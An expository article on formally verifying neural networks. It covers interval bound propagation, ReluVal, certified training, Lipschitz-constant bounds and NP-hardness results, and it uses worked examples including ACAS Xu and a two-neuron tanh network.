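# Interval, Lipschitz and Taylor Bounds for Verifying Neural Networks

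## What does it mean to prove a safety property of a neural network?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. It grew out of program verification, which proves properties of ordinary code, and takes many of its tools from optimisation and control theory. Such proofs are useful because networks are now used in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis, where a single wrong output can cause harm, and good test results don't show how a network behaves on untested inputs.

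Ordinary programs often have a specification to prove them against. In 1949 Alan Turing could prove that a small routine computes the factorial because the factorial has a definition. Nobody has a definition of what makes a picture show a cat. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes a similar point about dogs and remarks that anyone who could write down such a definition would probably not need a network. Because these definitions are missing, Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers it unrealistic to prove a network fully correct. Narrower requirements can still be exact: a robot stays below a speed limit, or an aircraft turns right when an intruder approaches from the left. Bollig adds fairness requirements, such as that a loan decision does not change with the applicant's gender.

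### Networks as functions

A feedforward network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers, one layer at a time. Layer i takes the numbers zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from z₀ = x.

The matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the biases, and the activation σ is a fixed function applied to each neuron's value separately. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant during verification. Three activations are common. ReLU(t) = max(0, t) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has the same shape between 0 and 1.

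A human reader can seldom tell what such a formula does, even though every part of it is visible. Bollig gives the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which computes the larger of its two inputs. If the weights were less tidy decimals, it would no longer be clear what the function is.

The graph of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, made of flat facets that meet at kinks. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth activations, with continuous first and second derivatives, so a network built from them has a gradient and a Hessian everywhere. For a single output, the gradient is the vector of first derivatives with respect to the inputs and measures how steeply the output rises in each direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how fast that steepness changes. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero on every facet and undefined at the kinks, so methods that rely on the Hessian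 need a smooth activation.

### The form of a safety property

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a property as an implication:

for every x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

Here X is the set of inputs under consideration and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Programmers call this pattern a pre-condition and a post-condition, as does *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

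X is usually an input box, in which each coordinate has its own interval, or a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of a reference input. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the norm ball is a box with equal sides. Unequal sides suit physical quantities better, since quantities such as speed and angle have different units. Wang, Pei and colleagues let each input coordinate vary within its own interval in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*.

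The outputs that X can actually produce form the reachable set, and the property holds exactly when the reachable set lies inside Y. A proof rarely requires the whole set. Suppose Y contains the outputs y with c·y ≤ d, for a fixed vector c and a fixed number d. Define the scalar function

J(x) = c·f(x) − d.

The property now holds exactly when the maximum of J over X is at most 0. If Y has several such inequalities, each one gives its own J, and all of them must satisfy this bound. If a classifier must keep the label i throughout X, each rival label j gives a J equal to the score of j minus the score of i, and every J must stay below zero. The property "this score is never the lowest" can be written the same way, with J as the lowest of the other scores minus the score in question, which must also stay below zero.

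After this reduction, we don't need to find the exact maximum. It is enough to find a number U ≤ 0 such that J(x) ≤ U for every x in X. Such a U is an output bound, and methods obtain it from intervals, limits on the derivatives, straight lines around each neuron's curve, or a search that splits the problem into smaller ones.

### An example from aviation

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify an early prototype made up of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

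Each network's five inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ in radians, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total and outputs five scores, one each for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

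Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties, φ1 to φ10. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.

X is a five-dimensional box with the outer limits of the widest of the ten properties: distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, and two angles that may take any value from −π to π. J(x) is the clear-of-conflict score minus 1,500.

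Reluplex, the solver named in the paper's title, proved φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. Some of the remaining properties were false. Property φ8 requires that, at large vertical separation, a network whose previous advisory was weak left either repeats it or gives clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input that violated this, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation. Property φ2 uses the same inputs as φ1 and requires that clear of conflict never has the highest score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A proof or counterexample therefore establishes whether a network satisfies a property, but deciding which properties to require still takes engineering judgement.

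### Tests, bounds and verdicts

Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider these tests insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network. Each test evaluates J at one point, so the largest value found in any number of tests is a lower bound on the maximum, while a proof requires an upper bound.

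Tests also leave large gaps between the inputs they check. A regular grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values along each input. Trying every input works for very small programs, and Manino and colleagues do this to establish the right answers for code that implements a single activation function. But five 32-bit inputs have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, more than 10⁴⁸. An output bound covers untested points as well as tested ones. Samples can also be used in a proof, but only with a limit on how much the output can change between them.

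A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete. An incomplete method typically computes a U that is larger than the true maximum, so the property may still hold when U exceeds 0. Refuting a property requires a specific input that violates it, and Liu and colleagues point out that a solver can be wrong if it reports a violation merely because its enlarged reachable set extends outside Y.

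### What exact answers cost

For ReLU networks, deciding whether X contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly check a proposed violation, but no known algorithm can quickly find one in every case where one exists. An algorithm that did could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false statements by "or", and must decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Each statement becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

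1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last neuron adds up the n clauses. Its output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would be a fast puzzle solver.

However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the extra neurons meant to exclude these values did not. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the argument, which concerns quick checking. Katz and colleagues had offered the violating input as evidence without showing that such an input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead record whether each ReLU is on or off. With that list fixed, the network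 is linear, so linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear constraints) finishes the check in polynomial time.

The repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰.

The problem remains hard even for shallow or narrow networks. Sälzer and Lange find it NP-hard with just one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that for exactly the form of J above, establishing that the single output of a network with one hidden layer is at most t is coNP-hard. (In coNP, "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly, here a counterexample, whereas in NP "yes" answers do.) Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove NP-completeness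 for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion about limits on width. Bournez and colleagues also show that if a network of this width runs repeatedly on its own output, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it ever reaches a given region.

It is unknown whether any algorithm can verify every tanh or sigmoid network exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that this question is equivalent to an open problem about real arithmetic with the exponential function. Verification becomes decidable if the verifier is allowed to be wrong about properties that hold or fail by less than some small δ, an approach *Verisig* (2018) takes for sigmoid networks. A "complete" verifier for smooth networks like these is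 therefore complete only up to a chosen tolerance. Bournez and colleagues find that verification with such a tolerance is NP-complete for the common smooth activations, even at a width of six neurons.

All these results concern the worst case, and verification is often faster in practice. Reluplex needed about four and a half days for its 41 proofs of φ1 and split on the state of a ReLU about 1.5 million times, which is slow but far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ steps. Wang and colleagues then proved, within four hours, a property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. For robustness properties, the best current verifiers can handle more than a million neurons, according to Manino and colleagues. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP. Any fast and sound bound must therefore be too loose to prove some true properties.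 It can still be tight enough for a given application if the looseness is smaller than the margin by which the property holds.

### A network with two neurons

That comparison is easiest to see on a network small enough to solve by hand. Take

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), for x in [0.4, 0.6], with the property f(x) ≤ 0.35.

This network has one input, two hidden tanh neurons with weights 2 and 1, and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. All biases are zero. The input box is a single interval, and J(x) = f(x) − 0.35.

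Tests at the left end, the middle and the right end give 0.2841, 0.2995 and 0.2966. All three pass. They would also pass if the limit were 0.300, and then the property would be false, because the true maximum is about 0.3003 and lies between two of the test points. Calculus finds it. The derivative,

f′(x) = 2(1 − tanh²(2x)) − (1 − tanh²(x)),

is zero where tanh²(x) = √5 − 2, that is, at x ≈ 0.531. The function rises up to this point and falls after it, so the minimum sits at one of the two ends, and the left end is lower. The true range is about [0.2841, 0.3003]. The property holds, with a margin of just under 0.05.

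This solution depended on an identity that expresses tanh(2x) through tanh(x), and no such identity is available for a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. A general method has to work from the weights and the box alone. Its upper bound for f cannot be lower than 0.3003, and it proves the property if the bound is no higher than 0.35. Across the box, tanh(2x) increases by 0.170 and tanh(x) by 0.157, but their difference varies by only 0.016 because they increase together. A method that bounds each neuron separately does not account for this cancellation, which makes the property harder to prove than the margin suggests.

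## How does interval arithmetic bound a network's output, and why are the bounds loose?

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method that bounds each neuron separately. It computes with intervals instead of numbers, and the result of each operation contains every value the operation could produce:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = the interval from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

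Multiplying an interval by a fixed number scales both ends, and swaps them if the number is negative. A function σ that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, turns [a, b] into [σ(a), σ(b)]. Albarghouthi notes that natural scientists have long used interval arithmetic to track how measurement errors accumulate, and that it first appeared in neural network verification in 2018.

### Interval bound propagation

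A feedforward network consists of affine steps and activations, so these rules are enough to propagate an input box through it layer by layer. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) gives the formulas for the lower and upper ends of a neuron's weighted sum. The lower end uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The upper end uses the opposite end of each input.

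The same calculation is shorter if we describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r, so that the interval is [c − r, c + r]. An affine layer then gives

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. The activation turns the result into [σ(c′ − r′), σ(c′ + r′)], and the centre and radius of this new interval go into the next layer. The minus signs disappear because an input can stray from its centre in either direction, so a weight of −3 can move the sum just as far as a weight of 3.

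IBP takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary run of the network because it needs two matrix products per layer instead of one. If the weights are intervals too, it takes at most four times the ordinary computation, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds the weights that a network could reach during training. The running time is still short. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, propagated intervals through four layers of 1,024 neurons in under a millisecond on a graphics processor.

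The proof that IBP is sound takes one step per layer. Suppose the true values entering a layer lie in the box computed for them. Each neuron's sum then lies in its computed interval, because the rules for sums and multiples include every possible value. Since σ never decreases, the neuron's output lies between σ of the lower end and σ of the upper end. The true values leaving the layer therefore lie in the next box. Since the input lies in the input box, repeating this step for each layer shows that the output lies in the last interval. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, so a program that rounds must round every lower end down and every upper end up.

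### The two-neuron network again

For f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [0.4, 0.6], the input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. The weights 2 and 1 turn this into [0.8, 1.2] for the first neuron and [0.4, 0.6] for the second. Applying tanh gives

tanh(2x) in [0.6640, 0.8337] and tanh(x) in [0.3799, 0.5371].

Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0.127, 0.454]. The upper end is above the limit of 0.35, so the proof fails. The interval is about twenty times as wide as the true range.

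Both neurons' intervals are exact, so the error comes from the subtraction. The upper bound of 0.454 combines the largest tanh(2x), which needs x = 0.6, with the smallest tanh(x), which needs x = 0.4, but x can't have both values at once. Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they depend on the same variable, which is called the dependency problem. Albarghouthi's smallest example is a network that computes x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], although the output is always 0.

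In centre-and-radius form, the information is lost when the radii are multiplied by |W|. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the centres correctly subtract, but both entries of |W| are 1, so the radii add.

### Why depth makes it worse

In a deep network this happens at every layer, and each layer starts from a box that is already too large. For example, a layer with two neurons might compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 from inputs a and b, with biases large enough to keep both ReLUs active. Two such layers in a row return a and b apart from a constant shift, so the true ranges keep their width. Interval arithmetic, however, multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, which doubles it every two layers. After twenty layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

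Xiang and colleagues prove that, for activations that are never steeper than 1, such as ReLU and tanh, the excess width is at most the width of the input box times the product of the weight matrices' norms. Each norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. This product can grow exponentially with depth, and each norm can be large if the layers are wide.

Szász and Bánhelyi measured the effect on six ReLU networks with inputs that varied over intervals of width 0.02. Plain interval arithmetic gave an average output width of 4.70 on a network with three layers of 50 neurons and 1,088.51 on one with four layers of 1,024. A method that tracks how neurons depend on each other gave 0.62 and 1.20 on the same two networks, so almost all of the width on the larger network was overestimation by interval arithmetic. The tighter method took about five times as long on that network,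 but still under 5 milliseconds.

### Cutting the box into parts

A smaller input box leaves less room for contradictory choices of x. We can therefore cut the box into parts, bound the output on each part, and take the largest of the upper bounds. This is still sound, since every input lies in some part. On the two-neuron network it gives:

| Equal parts | Largest upper bound | Excess over the true maximum | f(x) ≤ 0.35 proved? |
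|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.153 | no |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.081 | no |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.039 | yes |

The excess roughly halves whenever the number of parts doubles. Let K be a number such that the output interval is never more than K times as wide as the input box. Wang and colleagues show that if each input range of width w is cut into N equal pieces, the total excess width is at most 2Kw/N. The layer norms in the example give K = 2 · 2 = 4, so by this rule 33 parts would close the gap to 0.35. Four were enough, so although the rule guarantees convergence, it is a poor guide to how many parts are needed.

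The computation grows steeply with the number of inputs, because cutting each of d inputs into N pieces produces Nᵈ boxes. Halving the excess multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵈ. Four pieces per input give 4 boxes for one input and 1,024 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For an image with 784 pixels, even cutting each pixel's range in half would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10²³⁶.

Cutting only where the bound is still too loose avoids much of this work. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues discards a box if its output interval does not overlap the unsafe region and bisects it otherwise. On a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers, it needed 4,095 boxes, while their earlier method, which used boxes of equal size, needed 111,556. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, the numbers were 15 and 729. Only inputs that vary count towards d, so they could verify an image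 classifier with 400 inputs against changes to a patch of nine pixels, which took 512 bisections for one image. The exponential growth remains in the worst case, and better ways of choosing the next cut only delay it.

### ReluVal

ReluVal, a verifier Wang and colleagues built in 2018, combines bisection with a method that partly solves the dependency problem. The method bounds each neuron with two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one lower and one upper, instead of two numbers. Wang and colleagues call each pair of formulas a symbolic interval.

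A toy steering network shows how loose the bounds can be and two ways to tighten them. Its inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], its two hidden ReLU neurons receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first neuron minus the second. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, hence [0, 22] for the output, so the proof fails. Both neurons always receive positive values, so their ReLUs change nothing and the output simplifies to x + 2y, whose exact range is [6, 16]. Bisecting the range of y and using plain intervals on each half gives [2, 20], which is also enough for the proof.

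When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, no single linear formula describes the neuron, so ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0. It keeps the upper formula only if that formula is positive throughout the box, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value. Each replacement discards the dependence on the inputs that the neuron shared with other neurons through that formula. Smaller boxes also help here, because fewer ReLUs can switch inside them. The prototype handled only piecewise linear activations; a tanh curve would need a straight line above it and another below it.

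ReluVal computes intervals for the network's derivatives and bisects the input with the largest product of steepness and range width. If a derivative never changes sign, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range. When it cannot verify a box, it also runs the network at the box's midpoint, in case that point is a real counterexample.

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties of Katz and colleagues and on five of their own. These are some of the total running times:

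| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| φ2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| φ4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| φ6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| φ9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| φ12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as 200 times faster on average, which is hard to reconcile with such a spread. Over all fifteen properties, Reluplex took at least 420 hours in total and ReluVal about 49, a factor of 8.5. The true factor is larger, since Reluplex hit its time limit on some properties. But ReluVal can check its boxes on many processor cores at once, which is difficult for a solver like Reluplex, so the times reflect this parallelism as well as the difference between the two ideas.

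In the experiments, the symbolic formulas cut the average depth of bisection by 49 per cent compared with plain intervals. Since the number of boxes can double with each level, the running time fell by 99.99 per cent. The method also benefits from the network having only five inputs. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal verified 956 of 1,000 images when every pixel could change by at most 1, but only 721 when the limit was 2, and the share soon fell towards zero as the limit rose further. These results are from 2018, and later verifiers have outperformed both programs.

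### Training a network to have tight intervals

If we can choose the network, we can train one for which plain IBP works well. IBP training draws a box around each training example, computes interval bounds on the scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error the network would make if the worst scores within those bounds occurred together. The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so the usual gradient-based training can make them tighter.

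Training with the full boxes from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the approach, dealt with this. They minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss),

lowering κ from 1 to 0 while the boxes grew to full size over hundreds of passes through the data.

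Oddly, this crude bound is so far the best one to train with. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), only training with IBP makes bounds propagate more tightly through the network. Adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs that an attack can find, is no substitute. In Szász and Bánhelyi's measurements, a network with six layers of 500 neurons had an average interval width of 35.15 after ordinary training, while its two adversarially trained counterparts had widths of 96.23 and 29.60.

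A network with small weights and little cancellation has tight intervals, but it is less accurate because it is less able to fit complicated data. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network is proved to give the right label throughout the box. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gave the best certified accuracy at the time as 60.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks classified over 95 per cent of the unaltered images correctly.

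Newer methods reduce the trade-off by mixing IBP with adversarial training. SABR propagates only a small box around a point that an attack has found, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the worst-case loss and the loss under attack. Kaulen and colleagues used the same automated search to tune these two methods and two older ones, then compared the trade-offs each could reach. The newer methods were best when pixels could change by up to 2/255 of their range. At 8/255 all four were close, and plain IBP was among the best choices for higher accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been marginal since IBP training began. Their search at 8/255 accepted any network with at least 40 per cent ordinary and 25 per cent certified accuracy, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost at that radius.

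Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods on the test images, as is common in this area, to keep the results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, every method did worse. Their certificates also came from a complete verifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, so the figures don't measure what intervals alone can prove.

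### Is there always a network with tight intervals?

Zi Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, proved that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. This holds for almost any activation used in practice.

Mirman and colleagues proved an impossibility result that seems to contradict this. They consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the network's output should be negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so each can have an interval of any radius r below 1 around it without overlap. The network

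f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x| and has the right sign on all these intervals. For x in [−r, r], however, IBP lets both ReLUs reach r together and returns [1 − 2r, 1], so it proves that f is positive only for r below ½.

A better network could raise this limit, but no network makes the proof work for every r below 1. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at both ends of an interval, IBP's output bounds also include that value for some strictly smaller interval inside it. Here the value is 0, so the proof fails for some r below 1.

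The two theorems are compatible because the second applies only when one network must work at all radii up to the limit. For any single radius below 1, a suitable network still exists. Mirman and colleagues use their theorem to explain the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, but the benchmark uses a single fixed radius, so the theorem alone can't account for the gap.

Mirman and colleagues' result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive because it applies at a fixed radius α. Intervals cannot verify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points that are spaced 2 apart and alternate in sign. At radius ½, verification therefore fails on nine points, even though some network with one hidden layer is robust on them. Adding layers removes this obstacle, but a suitable network may still be hard to find. They cite a proof that translating an arbitrary network into one that intervals can analyse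 is NP-hard.

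## How is a Lipschitz constant computed, and what does it prove?

Interval arithmetic follows ranges of values through the network. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, so that one computed output says something about all the inputs nearby. For a function f with a single output, L is a Lipschitz constant on a set X if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The constant is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is a smaller set, such as an input box. Any larger number also satisfies the definition, so the aim is to find a small one.

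Suppose every x in X lies within a distance ε of a centre c. Setting y = c gives

f(x) ≤ f(c) + Lε.

Once L is known, computing this output bound takes one run of the network. The property J(x) ≤ 0 holds throughout X if J(c) + Lε ≤ 0. Equivalently, it holds at every point within −J(c)/L of c, as long as L is valid throughout that region.

For a classifier, this distance is the certified radius around an image. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) divides the lead of the correct label y over each rival j, f_y(c) − f_j(c), by a Lipschitz constant for that difference, and takes the smallest result. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses one constant L for the whole list of scores. Its radius is the smallest lead divided by √2 · L, because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times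 as much as the whole list. In both versions, multiplying all scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because the lead and the constant both grow tenfold.

The constant must also match the way we measure distance. On a box or a ball, the smallest L for a smooth function is the largest size its gradient reaches there. That size is the gradient's Euclidean length if distance is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute partial derivatives if distance is the largest change in any one coordinate. A Euclidean constant still works on a box, but ε must be the distance from the centre to a corner. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give the bound for a box with centre c and half-widths r₁, …, rₙ as f(c) + L√(r₁² + … + rₙ²). For 784 pixels with equal ranges, the square root is 28 times the half-width of one pixel's range.

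Finding the smallest L is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that even approximating it well is hard. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound on it. Sampling can give a constant that is too low, and a proof that uses such a constant is unsound. From the three tests of the two-neuron network in the first section, one would estimate a steepness of at most 0.154, but the steepness reaches 0.262 at x = 0.4.

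### The product of layer norms

The method that needs the least computation bounds each layer separately. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its norm, and an activation stretches them by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and ¼ for the sigmoid. Multiplying these bounds across all layers gives a global Lipschitz constant. Entesari and Fazlyab trace this bound to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and describe it as highly conservative.

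The two-neuron network, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), has only one input and one output, so we may use any of the common matrix norms. The largest row sum of absolute weights gives 4, as in the previous section. The Euclidean norm gives √5 · √2 ≈ 3.16, and the largest column sum gives 3 · 1 = 3. Taking the best of these, the bound on [0.4, 0.6] is

0.2995 + 3 · 0.1 ≈ 0.599,

which is worse than the 0.454 from plain intervals and far above the limit of 0.35. With L = 3, the property follows only within 0.0168 of the centre.

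The norms discard minus signs, as the radii did in interval arithmetic. The constant of 3 also allows both neurons to have slope 1 at once. The network's exact global constant is 1, the slope at x = 0, but even this gives 0.399. No global constant can prove the property from the centre of this box, because the network is steeper elsewhere.

### LipLT: subtracting a linear part

LipLT keeps some of the signs with little extra computation. It splits each activation into a linear term and a remainder, σ(z) = dz + ψ(z), which control theorists call a loop transformation. If the slope of σ lies between α and β, the slope of ψ lies between α − d and β − d. For tanh, whose slope lies between 0 and 1, choosing d = ½ leaves a remainder whose slope is at most ½ in absolute value.

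For a network with one hidden layer, the constant becomes

L(d) = ‖W₂‖ · ‖RW₁‖ + ‖W₂DW₁‖.

D is the diagonal matrix of the subtracted slopes d, and R holds the largest absolute slope each remainder can have. The second term multiplies the weights before taking the norm, so weights with opposite signs can cancel. In the two-neuron network, d = ½ gives a bound of ½ · 3 + ½ · |2 − 1| = 2 instead of 3. Deeper networks need the same split at every layer, which produces a sum of such terms. The calculation uses only matrix products and norms, which graphics processors compute quickly.

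Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, make LipLT local. They first bound the range of values that enters each neuron on the given box, then use only the slopes that occur in that range. Each neuron then has its own α and β, which complicates the choice of d. The midpoint of the slope range is the best choice when all neurons share the same range, but Sharifi and Fazlyab show with a small example that it may not be when the ranges differ.

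Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Both neurons receive x₁ + 2x₂. The first output adds the two neurons, and the second adds the first neuron to twice the second. The slopes lie in [0.2, 0.8] for one neuron and [0.6, 0.7] for the other. In Euclidean norm, the results are:

| Slopes subtracted | Remainder term | Linear term | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.22 | 0 | 6.22 |
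| midpoints (0.5, 0.65) | 1.78 | 4.78 | 6.56 |
| half the upper limits (0.4, 0.35) | 3.11 | 2.98 | 6.09 |
| optimum, about (0.5, 0.24) | 3.23 | 2.73 | 5.96 |

The midpoint choice makes the remainder small, but its total is worse than the naive bound. The naive bound uses the upper limits of the two slopes, which form the vector (0.8, 0.7) of length 1.063. The midpoint choice splits this vector into (0.5, 0.65) and (0.3, 0.05), with lengths 0.820 and 0.304. These point in different directions, so the sum of their lengths, 1.124, is greater than the length of the original vector. Cancellation in the linear term could have offset the increase, but there is none here because all the weights are positive.

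Sharifi and Fazlyab instead subtract half of each upper limit. The two parts are then equal vectors whose lengths add up to exactly 1.063, so the result cannot exceed the naive bound. Finding the optimum of 5.96 requires a numerical search. Little improvement is possible beyond it, because the network's steepness would be 5.95 if both neurons had their steepest slopes at once.

### Bounds on each derivative

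We can also apply interval arithmetic to derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and for a single output it is the gradient. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with the activation slopes in between. Only the slopes vary with the input x, so intervals for the slopes give an interval for each derivative.

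On [0.4, 0.6], the first neuron receives values in [0.8, 1.2], where the slope of tanh lies between 0.305 and 0.559. The second receives [0.4, 0.6], where the slope lies between 0.712 and 0.856. Since f′(x) is twice the first slope minus the second,

2 · 0.305 − 0.856 ≤ f′(x) ≤ 2 · 0.559 − 0.712,

which puts f′ in about [−0.246, 0.407]. The larger absolute value, 0.407, is a local Lipschitz constant. The output bound is 0.2995 + 0.0407 ≈ 0.340, and the property is proved without cutting the box.

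The dependency problem has not gone away. The upper end combines the first neuron's slope at x = 0.4 with the second neuron's slope at x = 0.6. But the error now sits in the derivative, and multiplying by ε = 0.1 shrinks it before it reaches the output. These are the constants so far, with the exact ones for comparison:

| Constant | L | Upper bound on f | f(x) ≤ 0.35 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms, global | 3 | 0.599 | no |
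| LipLT, global | 2 | 0.499 | no |
| Exact global constant | 1 | 0.399 | no |
| LipLT, local, half the upper limits | 1.118 | 0.411 | no |
| Intervals for the derivative | 0.407 | 0.340 | yes |
| Exact local constant | 0.262 | 0.326 | yes |

Local LipLT with midpoints would also give 0.407 here, because the output weights have opposite signs and the linear parts nearly cancel. Half the upper limit is therefore a safe choice of d, but not always a good one. Even the exact local constant, in the last row, leaves the bound 0.025 above the true maximum, because the bound allows the steepest slope in the box to continue all the way from the centre to the edge.

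In deep networks, multiplying intervals layer by layer quickly gives loose bounds. RecurJac, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, works backwards from the output and checks the sign of each intermediate derivative. If the sign is certain, it determines which end of the next slope interval is the worst case, so the algorithm can treat that slope as a fixed number. It then merges the fixed slopes into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a shallower network, and repeats the procedure. Only derivatives of uncertain sign need the crude interval product. The recursion multiplies the amount of computation by at most the number of layers.

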